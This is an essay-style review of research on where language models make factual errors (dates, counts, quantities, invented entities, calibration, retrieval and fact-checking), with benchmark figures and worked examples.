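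A test like this has to rule out shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because it associates Johansson with that country, without working out that the year was 1984. Greenblatt reduced this problem by linking largely unrelated facts.

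The models were good at adding two recalled numbers. Asked for sums such as the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168), Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 85.7%. When they had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, their scores dropped to 36.0% and 7.3%. Claude could evidently do most of the additions, but it had trouble using a sum it had not written down to look up another fact, which is the step that failed in the small transformer.

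Gemini's figures are less certain than Claude's because users cannot turn off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, but the software may sometimes have hidden the reasoning. Gemini's 60% score also depended on placing the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. Without this filler, it scored 46%. The numbers contain no useful information, so the extra tokens apparently helped by letting the model do more computation.

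### Counts and totals

A model can get a count wrong because of how it classified the items or how it added them up. The US has 23 states with an ocean coast, but 30 if the Great Lakes are included. A model that answers 30 may have counted correctly but used a different definition from the question writer's. The Japanese quiz, in which GPT-4o did slightly worse on numerals, included a question of this kind.

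The counting questions in *Test of Time* avoid both problems because they include the facts and the counting rule. One question is how many entities had a certain relation between 1952 and 1957, including relations that ended in 1952 or started in 1957. Claude 3 Sonnet often counted far too many, while the other two models made smaller errors. Missing one item out of six makes a count 17% too low, so it would still be marked wrong under a fairly generous percentage margin.

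Adding up recalled facts is also hard when a model has to answer immediately. Greenblatt tested sums of up to ten facts, such as ages at death, atomic numbers and the number of operas Verdi composed. Accuracy on sums of five facts was lower than the roughly 50% Greenblatt had expected. The models still did better on these sums than on chains with the same number of facts, probably because they could recall the facts in parallel.

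A program can count reliably, but the model still has to decide what to count. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a model that had to sort a list of 3,182 general-knowledge questions by kind and count them. Software couldn't classify the questions with a simple rule, so the model wrote a program that processed them in batches. At one point the program handled only the first 1,000, although the instructions covered all 3,182 and forbade estimates. Any total from that step would be exact for those 1,000 questions but would leave out the other 2,182.

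### The effect of written steps and code

In *PRIMETIME*, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2025) measured how written steps affect performance on date problems. They asked whether someone who needs 250 days to prepare for an event, and starts on a given date, will be ready in time. In one example, the person starts on 2 January 2028 and the event is on 27 August. Adding 250 days gives 8 September, so the answer is no. Guessing would be right about half the time.

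Each model answered 100 questions under several different instructions, and these are the ranges of its scores:

| Model | Asked for an answer | Asked to work step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 99–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97–100% | 99–100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98–100% | 97–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54–68% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 60–71% | 75–86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47–53% | 79–87% |
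| GPT-4 Turbo | 48–51% | 47–49% |

When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its steps, its accuracy rose from little better than guessing to perfect. This is strong evidence that it had learned how to do the calculation but couldn't complete it without writing it out. GPT-4 Turbo did not improve, so written steps help only if the model can carry them out.

The left-hand column doesn't always show what models can do without intermediate steps, because Gemini models wrote out their working without being asked and some OpenAI models reason without showing the user. GPT-5 also did oddly worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini, by a large margin. The settings or the way answers were extracted may explain this better than a difference in ability.

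A separate task in the same study asked models only to add 250 days to a date in a standard format. Asking for written steps sometimes lowered accuracy on this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96–100% without the request and 71–86% with it. When models failed, they typically missed the right date by more than 100 days. These errors are much larger than the one-day errors common in *Test of Time*, which suggests that the procedure failed entirely.

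Date addition is also easy to learn, within limits. After 50,000 training examples, a model with half a billion parameters added 250 days correctly every time. When the number of days ranged from 1 to 10,000, it reached only 12.3% accuracy after a million examples. It had learned a narrow version of the skill, which is consistent with the poor transfer between date problems that Abbood and colleagues found.

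#### Current models with time and tools

Weak arithmetic is no longer common to all language models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from researchers in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and every answer was a number or sequence of numbers that would be hard to guess. With web search and the ability to run code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation.

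Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked, they found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Astra's one real failure was on a problem that asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved that problem either.

Without web search, Astra still solved 46 of the 50, the same number as Claude Opus 5.5. Both could run code throughout, so the test doesn't measure how well they calculate unaided. That matters less for users whose assistant can also run code, since finding the number of days between two known dates should then be trivial.

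Many of the weaker models' mistakes had little to do with arithmetic. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 found a relevant paper for one problem but applied its formulas for five dimensions to a problem with four. Claude Opus 5.5 once took its starting values from a paper instead of using the ones in the question. GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, which made the later answers wrong. Doing the calculations in code would not have corrected any of these errors.

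### Quick answers and figures stated in passing

Models have less opportunity to calculate in much everyday use, where developers may turn reasoning off to save time or money. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 45% of fairly easy competition mathematics problems correctly when it had to respond immediately, and 51% when filler text was added. Errors in quick answers are therefore likely to include durations across months of different lengths, counts of more than a few items, and facts that depend on a result the model has not written out.

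A model may also include a derived figure that nobody asked for. For example, it might write that Helga Morrow "ran the port authority for eleven years, from 1990 to 2001". Here the model has to recall or calculate the duration before it has written the dates. If it writes "from 1990 to 2001, a total of eleven years", the dates are already in the text when it reaches the duration. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that the second order should be more reliable, though they tested short answers and not biographies. A model that reasons first could calculate the figure in advance, but it might not do so for a minor detail.

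Comparisons made in passing can be wrong even when the model can give the correct figures. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports tests in which models, for example, picked the shorter of two rivers and separately estimated each length. Some choices contradicted the model's own estimates and followed surface cues, such as how well known each river was. Reasoning doesn't guarantee a sound comparison either. In one case, a model's reasoning placed the Breg, a German river, in Croatia and went back and forth on whether it was longer than the Krka before correctly concluding that it was shorter.

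Models can also get ages and phrases such as "ten years ago" wrong because these depend on today's date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a test with 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Each answer implied a year that the model treated as the present. No model's answers all implied the same year, and the implied years were generally too early.

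Morrow, born on 9 March 1951, would be 75 in December 2026. A model that uses December 2024 as the current date will calculate her age as 73, even if it has the right birth date and subtracts correctly. Software can prevent this error by giving the model the current date, but the model could still copy "73" from an article written two years earlier.

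## Whether models are less sure, or decline, where they err

A model that would get a birthday wrong does less harm if it says it isn't sure or gives no date. If models expressed less confidence about dates than about places, users could check the doubtful dates, and the higher error rate for dates would matter less. Much of the evidence is about something slightly different, such as how stable correct answers are or how models respond to questions about things that don't exist.

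### How easily a correct answer breaks

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, tested how stable models' correct factual answers are by raising the temperature. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to the model's own probabilities. Higher temperatures bring those probabilities closer together, so that two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25% at a temperature of 2.

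For each of five models, the researchers collected 3,000 closed-book questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They then raised the temperature in steps of 0.2, up to 2, and asked each question ten times per step. The breaking temperature, *t*, is the first one at which accuracy falls below 50%. They also measured the entropy of the original answer, *H*, which is 0 when all the probability is on one token and 1 when it is spread evenly over ten. The simplest version of their Factual Robustness Score combines the two:

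$$f = (1-H)(t+1) - \frac{H}{t+1}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{f+1}{f+2}$$

If a model gives 1931 as the year of a *Dracula* film, and the answer has an entropy of 0.1 and breaks at 1.6, then *f* is 2.30 and the score is 0.77. If the model names a physicist, and that answer has an entropy of 0.4 and breaks at 0.8, the score is 0.65. An answer that never breaks gets a score of 1.

To compare question types, the researchers took each model's 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring answers. Of the numeric answers in these two groups, the share in the top group was as high as 72.9% for one model. The highest share for places was 64.9%, and names of people were the least stable. The comparison leaves out the middle 1,000 answers, so 72.9% is not a share of all numeric answers. If a model had 280 numeric answers in the top group, 216 in the middle and 104 in the bottom, the published figure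 would be 72.9%, but only 47% of all its numeric answers would be in the top group.

Tied scores are a further problem. An answer that breaks can score at most 0.8, and Qwen2.5 14B averaged 0.935, so at least two-thirds of its answers must have scored exactly 1. Its top 1,000 therefore came from more than 2,000 tied answers, and the researchers don't say how they chose among them. If the software kept the original order, the top group could depend on which question set came first.

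#### Stable answers and frequent errors

This result is compatible with *DefAn*, in which models got nearly every rank and census count wrong, because Fastowski and colleagues measured stability only among correct answers. Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 numeric questions correctly and 600 of 1,000 questions about people. If 150 of the correct numbers and 300 of the correct names are stable, the numbers are more stable (75% against 50%), even though the model gets numeric questions wrong twice as often (80% against 40%).

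Their numeric category also includes years, which are probably easier to recall than a university's rank. They cut answers off after five tokens and required an exact match at the start, so the sample could not include long names.

Because of the same selection, we can't tell from the score whether wrong answers are less stable than right ones. A model might give a false birth year as consistently as a true one, and a user would need to know whether it does.

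#### Whether short answers explain the difference

Fastowski and colleagues suggest that numbers are more stable because they are shorter, which leaves fewer chances for error. The arithmetic supports this in principle. If each token has an 80% chance of being right, a two-token answer is right 64% of the time and a four-token answer only 41% of the time, which is low enough to count as broken.

They did not test this explanation, and their results fit it badly. Llama 3 splits 1931 into two tokens, but Qwen uses one per digit, so by this explanation a year in Qwen should be about as fragile as a four-token name. Yet numeric answers were the most stable in all five models. The number of uncertain choices may matter more than the number of tokens. For a film from the twentieth century, the 1 and the 9 are almost certain, so only the last two digits can easily go wrong. But "Niels" makes "Bohr"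 almost certain too, so this doesn't obviously explain why years would be more stable than names.

Grading may explain part of the gap. An answer had to contain the reference answer, so "Bohr" would fail if the reference was "Niels Bohr". A few introductory words could also push a name past the five-token limit. A year has fewer acceptable forms. A simple test would be to compare names and numbers of equal token length.

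### Asking a model how sure it is

Users can't see token probabilities, but they can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. Wei and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to answer SimpleQA questions with a best guess and a confidence percentage. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones.

The researchers also asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and checked how often the most frequent answer was right. This was a better guide to accuracy. For o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy, so answers it gave 60 times out of 100 were right about 60% of the time.

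Repetition is an awkward way to compare claim types, though, because it relies on software to match equivalent answers. Wei and colleagues matched strings, so "9 March 1951" and "March 9, 1951" would count as two answers and make the model look less sure of the date. Matching by meaning also produces errors. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that standard matching software often fails to match a numeral with the same number written in words, and often treats nearby dates as equivalent. A model that alternates between 9 and 11 March could therefore look certain.

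Newer models state their confidence more accurately. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 200 questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect, was 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.067 for GPT-5, compared with 0.141 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. The one human tester had a gap of 0.053, better than all three models, but one person's result is weak evidence about people in general.

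More accurate models are not always better calibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), researchers asked models for their confidence at several points during multi-step tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than a 32-billion-parameter model but had about twice the calibration error (0.248 against 0.125). Calibration also varies by subject. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) found that 12 models were worse calibrated on questions specific to one language and its culture than on general ones.

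All these figures pool the claim types, which can hide large differences between them. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of 100 dates and 100 places, and gets 65 of the dates and 95 of the places right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it looks calibrated, although it is overconfident about dates and underconfident about places. A separate calibration curve for each answer type would be more useful here than another overall score.

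### Ranges for quantities

With quantities, a model can also express doubt by giving a range. If it gives many 90% ranges, about 90% of them should contain the true value. In practice far fewer do:

| Test | Range requested | Ranges containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues: rough estimates | 99% | About 65% |
| Hobor and colleagues: population statistics | 95% | 9–44%, depending on the model and settings |
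| *CausalDS*: effects estimated from data | 95% | 39% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko: forecasts | 90% | 62–79%, depending on the model |

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small commercial models for confidence ranges on questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers to the nearest power of ten. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly made the ranges more likely to contain the answer. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained it 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%.

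When the researchers instead built the ranges from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini gave to possible answers, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90%. So the probabilities reflected doubt that the stated ranges left out. The method suits these questions unusually well because the answer is a small whole number that the model can often write as one token. It would be harder to apply to a town's population.

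The lowest coverage comes from *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 11 models to estimate figures such as the percentage of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness. They had calculated these figures from survey data, and published sources did not give them in that form. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, GPT-5.2's 20.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's 9.5%. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently improve their results.

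Prompt wording may have made the models look worse than they are. At least one prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey report usually means the margin of error from sampling. If 500 people answered and 40% said yes, that margin is about four percentage points either side. A model could have been giving the survey's likely margin instead of its own uncertainty about the figure. Even so, some point estimates were far from the true values. On American health statistics, the median estimate was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%.

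Hobor and colleagues fixed the coverage with a simple correction. They used 30% of the answers to measure how large the errors were relative to the stated ranges, then widened the remaining ranges to match. If 95% of the errors are within three times the width of the stated range, a range of 35–45% becomes 10–70%. The corrected range may be too wide to be useful, and the method needs questions with known answers that resemble the new ones.

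Results were better in *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), which has 1,000 forecasting questions, such as how large the silver shortage would be in 2025. Models could search older news articles, so this was not a test of memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% ranges contained the outcome 79.1% of the time, and GPT-5.4's did 75.3% of the time. For most models, the ranges contained the outcome more than 80% of the time when the answer was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was over 100,000.

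Models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off. The width of a range can therefore help readers decide which figures to check first, even though the ranges are too narrow.

Two further tests found that models' numeric estimates are weaker than they look. The 39% figure in the table comes from *CausalDS* (2026), which tested models on data analysis and covered more than 2,200 ranges. *OpenEstimate* (2025) found that models' estimates, including their stated uncertainty, were about as informative as five samples from the underlying data. For average height, that would be like measuring five people.

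Finding out whether models are more overconfident about quantities than about names or dates would require the same test on all three. A model could give a range for a birth year, or a list of towns that it is 90% sure includes the birthplace. Without those results, the low coverage for quantities doesn't show that models are more overconfident about them.

### Questions about things that do not exist

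Declining to answer is the clearest sign that a model is unsure, and one way to test for it is to ask questions that have no answer. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 62,000 terms and names, including "Delta Air train crash" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it happened or began. Any answer that treated the thing as real counted as a hallucination.

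Mistral 7B invented a date in 23.7% of cases, a place in 38.5% and a meaning in 50.5% when asked about things that do not exist. When asked directly whether these things existed, it wrongly said that 22.8% of them did.

Larger and newer models were not reliably better. These percentages are for a subset of 1,200 invented events, works and places:

| Model | Accepted that it exists | Invented a meaning | Invented a date | Invented a place |
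|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

Every model tested on this subset invented places more often than dates. In *FactNet*, by contrast, GPT-4o got dates wrong much more often than places. One possible explanation is that models are more likely to decline when asked for a date, which would make missing dates less dangerous than missing places.

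The questions themselves may explain this difference. Many of the invented names contain a place, so a model can answer "Melbourne" by reading the name of the festival. A fairer comparison would use names with no geographical clue. The place questions about terms also included where a term "is commonly used", which a model could answer with a field such as cardiology rather than a location. With the real subjects in *FactNet*, GPT-4o rarely declined, and it did so at about the same rate for every claim type, so it showed no special caution about dates.

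The model matters much more than whether the answer is a date or a place. On this subset, the rate of invented dates ranged from 1.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 77.3% for Gemma 3 12B. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar split on questions about people, where some models often refuse and others always produce a confident biography.

Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Qwen models, which invented the least, also tended to decline more questions about well-known things, so a low rate of invention is not always a sign of good judgment. Responses in which a model declines can still contain false claims about something related, as Jung and Gonen found in 11 of the 64 they checked. For example, Mistral 7B called the Delta crash "not a widely known aviation incident" and then described a different collision at Los Angeles airport.

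These tests are probably relevant to obscure facts as well. Across models and question types, the rate at which models declined questions about invented things correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare real things, but at only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. Web search often prevents models from making up answers about things that don't exist, because a search for a nonexistent festival finds nothing. It helps less when a rare subject has a few web pages but none of them gives the date.

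### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Research on models' internal workings offers an explanation for why a model declines one question and makes up an answer to another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, takes to produce answers, and found circuits that make it decline by default. When the model recognises a subject, other internal features suppress those circuits and let it answer, as the researchers explain in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*.

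A model can fail to decline when it recognises a name but doesn't have the detail requested. Suppose Claude has seen Helga Morrow's name in several articles about the port of Trieste, none of which gives her birthday. If asked for it, the model writes a date because the name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal. An unfamiliar name would have left the refusal in place. The risk may therefore be greatest for moderately well-known people, whose names the model recognises but whose details it doesn't know.

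The researchers tested the mechanism by asking Claude about Michael Batkin, an invented person, while activating the features for known subjects and suppressing the refusal. Claude then confidently made up an answer, according to Sify's *AI hallucinations are a lie*. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it shows only what can cause a made-up answer, not how many ordinary errors begin this way. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, reports that Ferrando and colleagues found matching features in a small Google model and confirmed their effect with similar interventions.

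If recognition depends on the subject, a model should decline about equally often whether the question asks for a birthday or a birthplace. GPT-4o's nearly identical rates in *FactNet* fit this, although it declined so rarely that a real difference would be hard to see. Jung and Gonen's results fit less well, because the models they tested treated dates and places differently for the same invented name. But they also found that models invented more about names that closely resembled real ones. That correlation was weak, at 0.21, but partial recognition would produce it.

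Refusals and invented answers may also differ in whether a single feature inside the model identifies them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a search through 32,768 internal features of a small model. One feature produced the opening word of a refusal, typically "As". The same search on wrong answers found features for topics and phrasing, but none that marked an answer as made up. This suggests that a general detector for invented answers would be hard to build, at least from single features in a model of that size.

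It may be possible to build detectors for specific types of error. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some internal features to number substitutions and others to swapped names. If that holds in larger models, a detector trained on wrong names could miss wrong numbers, and developers would have to test it on each type separately. Checks that rely only on token probabilities have done poorly so far. For example, they raised many false alarms on biographies written by ChatGPT.

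## Predicting where a deployed model will fail

Someone who has to check a model's answer rarely has time to check every claim in it. Error rates by claim type might show where to start. Suppose GPT-4o writes a paragraph about a politician from memory, with three dates, four links to people or organisations, two quantities and one place. With the English error rates from Shen and colleagues, the expected number of errors is

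$$3(0.342) + 4(0.317) + 2(0.165) + 0.128 \approx 2.8$$

If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten claims are right would be

$$0.658^3 \times 0.683^4 \times 0.835^2 \times 0.872 \approx 0.04$$

So the paragraph almost certainly needs checking, but claim type helps much less in deciding which claims to check. A reader with time to check three claims would find 1.03 errors on average by picking the dates and 0.83 by picking at random. Checking all seven dates and relations would find 83% of the errors, but that means checking 70% of the claims. Ranking the ten claims by type gives an AUROC of about 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing.

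### Why these rates do not carry over

Even for GPT-4o, the overall error rate varied by language, from 22.4% in the top tier of languages to 44.1% in the lowest. If every type's rate rose in proportion, the same paragraph would contain about 5.4 errors.

The pattern of errors can also differ greatly between products. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which turn a medical consultation into a written note. In 44 of the 618 verified errors, the note replaced a relative time such as "yesterday" with an invented calendar date. One product made 40 of these errors, another made four and the third made none. The product with 40 invented dates had the fewest distorted diabetes test results, at four, compared with six and 11 for the others. A hospital that used one scribe's error rates to decide what to check in another's notes could look for the wrong errors.

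Reliability also depends on what the claim is about. *Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity* (2023) found that ChatGPT got 55% of its facts about lakes wrong, but only 21% of its facts about cities. The model is old, but this 34-point gap is larger than the gap between GPT-4o's dates and places. ChatGPT's errors about places were mostly in numbers such as elevation, area and population, which looks like the opposite of the result for GPT-4o.

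#### Errors come in groups

Another problem with the 4% figure is that errors in one answer are not independent. If a model confuses Helga Morrow with another port official, it will probably get her birthday, home town and employer all wrong.

Suppose half the paragraphs are about well-known people, with half the average error rate, and the other half are about obscure people, with one and a half times the average rate. The expected number of errors is still 2.8, but the chance of a perfect paragraph rises from 4% to 11%. Because the overall average is unchanged, the paragraphs that do contain errors have more of them on average.

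In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) found evidence that errors cluster within particular reports. They had three small models fill in 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports. The best model was 86.0% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points between reports. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be about 2.6 points. In the worst reports, accuracy fell below 65% because unusual formatting or many negated findings caused a run of errors. So finding one error in an answer is a good reason to check the rest of it, including claims of other types.

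### Other predictors

Here is how much accuracy changed with claim type and with five other predictors:

| Predictor | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim type | GPT-4o: places and dates | 21 points |
| Popularity | Gemini 3 Pro: stored facts from the most- and least-visited pages | 21 points |
| Required precision | Gemini 2.5 Pro: numeric answers with and without an accepted range | About 10 points |
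| Number of steps | Gemini 3 Pro: two-step and three-step questions, without written reasoning | 26 points |
| Age | Several models: current and superseded medical guidelines | A relative fall of 46–75% |
| Agreement | GPT-5: cases where two answers agreed and where they didn't | 56 points |

The rows come from different tests, so most of the differences between them mean little. Agreement is far enough ahead to take seriously.

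Kalai and colleagues had models answer each SimpleQA question twice. Their scores imply that, for every 100 questions, GPT-5's two answers agreed on 56, and 42 of those were right (75%). Of the 37 first answers that the second attempt contradicted, seven were right (19%). For the other three models, the same calculation gives a gap of 40 to 53 points between these two accuracy rates. These estimates assume that both sets of scores use the same first answers. Comparing two answers doubles the cost and misses errors that a model repeats, but it works on any type of claim.

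A model's confidence can be much less useful. In the multiple-choice tests of *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models were right 45% of the time when they picked an obscure option and 3% of the time when they picked a famous one, but their confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. Accuracy on famous options was probably so low because the questions used famous names as tempting wrong answers. But *Popular but Wrong* (2025) describes a similar error in open questions, where a model asked who directed a film may name a better-known director instead of the right one. So although answers about famous subjects are more likely to be right, a famous answer to a question about an obscure subject is worth checking.

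Studies seem to conflict on whether models are more reliable about older facts. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models did best on historical and timeless questions and worse on those about the 2000s to 2020s. But in the medical study in the table, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level when researchers changed the year in questions about current guidelines to that of an older guideline. I think both results make sense if a fact's age matters less than whether it has been replaced. Most later text uses the new guideline instead of the old one, while the date of a treaty stays the same.

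A model can be unreliable even on events from before its published cutoff date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that one model can have several partial cutoffs, and that the declared date can be wrong by months or years.

#### Combining predictors

To measure how much claim type adds, researchers would need to include it in a statistical model with the other predictors. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, leaves it out. The study related features of 369,837 questions to GPT-4o's errors. The researchers reworded each question six times and called it safe if GPT-4o got every version right, borderline if it failed one to three, and risky if it failed four or more.

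Vague questions had 2.4 times the odds of falling into a riskier group, and questions with complicated clauses had 1.8 times the odds. Questions that GPT-4o could answer from the information given or from general knowledge had about a third of the odds. Naming a person, place or other entity, the feature closest to claim type, made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01). But this feature doesn't separate a question about a person's birthday from one about their birthplace, since both name the person.

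Smith and colleagues found that model size and topic frequency explained 74–94% of the variation in recall within individual model families. That leaves little for other predictors to explain, but claim type hardly varied because every item was an academic reference.

Trained error detectors mostly use a model's internal signals. *HaluNet* (2025) combines token probabilities, entropy and the network's internal values, and does not use a label for claim type. *PredictaBoard* (2025) describes earlier programs that predicted a model's success on individual questions from more than 100 tasks better than the model's own confidence did.

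Detectors have trouble with new subjects, though. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a detector for the small model Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches. The last score is barely better than the 0.60 we got from claim type in the worked example. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that, even on the most severe errors, the best scores were 0.92 for mathematics, 0.75 for history and 0.65 for counting. Different signals worked best in different subjects.

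None of these studies reports how much adding claim type improves its predictions. I expect a small gain over using agreement and popularity alone. Claim type might be more useful for deciding which detector to trust, since a score that works for arithmetic may be nearly useless for counts.

### When the model can search or read documents

With search and other tools, models answer nearly all the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, so the order of difficulty in closed-book tests may no longer matter. That order reversed in the ultrasound reports, where the best model was 97.3% accurate on dates, 92.7% on numbers, 80.0% on free text and 77.3% on categories. The model could copy dates and numbers from the reports, but many categories required interpretation, such as recognising that a report had ruled something out. The date accuracy is based on only two fields per report, or about 98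 values.

Copying is harder when a source contains many similar figures. Kim and Huang (*FinRetrieval*, 2026) asked AI agents for 500 specific financial figures. Claude Opus 4.5 was 90.8% accurate with access to a structured database, but only 19.8% accurate with web search alone. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which sells the database, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

The 19.8% accuracy also makes Claude look worse than it was, because the scoring counts giving up as a wrong answer. With web search alone, Claude gave up 55% of the time. If that is a share of all questions, it gave a wrong figure on about 25% of them. Gemini 3 Pro was 69.2% accurate and almost never gave up, so it gave a wrong figure on about 30%. Claude was much less useful, but it may have given slightly fewer wrong figures.

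Part of the remaining difficulty was choosing the right period. Claude was 5.6 points less accurate on companies outside the US, and Kim and Huang traced this to differences in how companies name their fiscal years. For example, one company may call the year ending in March 2025 "fiscal 2024" and another "fiscal 2025". An agent that picks the wrong year copies a real figure from the right table, so its mistake about time looks like a numeric error.

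*FinanceComplexQA* (2026) describes similar failures, in which models find the right table but read the wrong row, or find the right company but not the right period. According to *FinSAgent* (2026), better retrieval leaves numeric precision as the main remaining problem, but the evidence for this is weak because it consists of about four errors (15% of roughly 26).

#### Bad sources and old sources

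A model also has to judge whether the information it finds is reliable. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) tested this on 13 models, using only numeric questions. Each model answered a question, was told that a named news site gave a particular figure, and answered again. The site's reliability had almost no effect on how far models changed their answers (a correlation of 0.03), and its popularity had only slightly more (0.07).

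When its first answer was right and the site's figure was wrong, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53% of the time. Models made the best use of outside figures on the question sets where they were already most accurate. If that also holds for real searches, search will help least on the questions that models answer least accurately. However, these tests presented single claims in a conversation, while a real search usually returns several pages that a model can compare.

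Outdated documents pose a similar danger. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed. When given an outdated document, a Llama model changed 30% of its answers from right to wrong and a Qwen model 37%. In a further test on 50 reversals, changing only the date for which the models had to answer, while keeping the old evidence the same, helped only a little. Telling the models when the old evidence had stopped applying almost eliminated the problem in the larger ones. A company that keeps its own documents could therefore prevent many of these errors by recording when each one expires.

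### Models as fact-checkers

A second model could check the claims that people don't have time to check. Much of the research on checking numbers and dates builds on QuanTemp, a 2024 collection of more than 15,000 real claims from 45 fact-checking organisations. According to *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), the collection covers statistics, comparisons, intervals and temporal claims, with each claim labelled true, false or conflicting.

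Later researchers have tried to improve the checker's reasoning. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) had models reason through a claim several times and trained a second program to judge the attempts. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, turned this into a competition with 20 attempts per claim, in English, Spanish and Arabic. They cite earlier studies in which numerical claims were harder for models to verify than other claims, but their dataset can't be used to test this because it contains only numerical and temporal claims.

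Evidence published after a claim can also give away the answer. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) introduced a successor, QuanTemp++, meant to exclude such evidence. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) found that 4.1% of the evidence in QuanTemp++ was published after the claim, though it had to infer most dates from web addresses and search snippets.

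I think the mix of claims is a bigger problem. Only 5.5% of the 710 validation claims used for that test (about 39) were true, so a program that rejected every claim would be 94.5% accurate. Fact-checkers choose claims that look false, but most claims in a model's answer are true. A checker trained on claims that fact-checkers chose could therefore raise far too many false alarms on a model's answers.

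Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, a study from October, used claims that models had actually made. They took 85 questions based on misleading posts on Japanese social media and split the models' answers into 1,913 claims. Among the claims that the evidence could settle, 21% were false. The checkers' scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported claims, refuted claims and claims without enough evidence:

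| What the checker received | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 0.549 | 0.600 |
| The claim and the deciding passage | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| The claim and up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 |

Both models were far from reliable even when given the deciding passage. They also did worse on the most important claims, those that directly answered the question. With a longer extract from the right page, Claude judged 67% of these claims correctly, compared with 77% of the supporting details.

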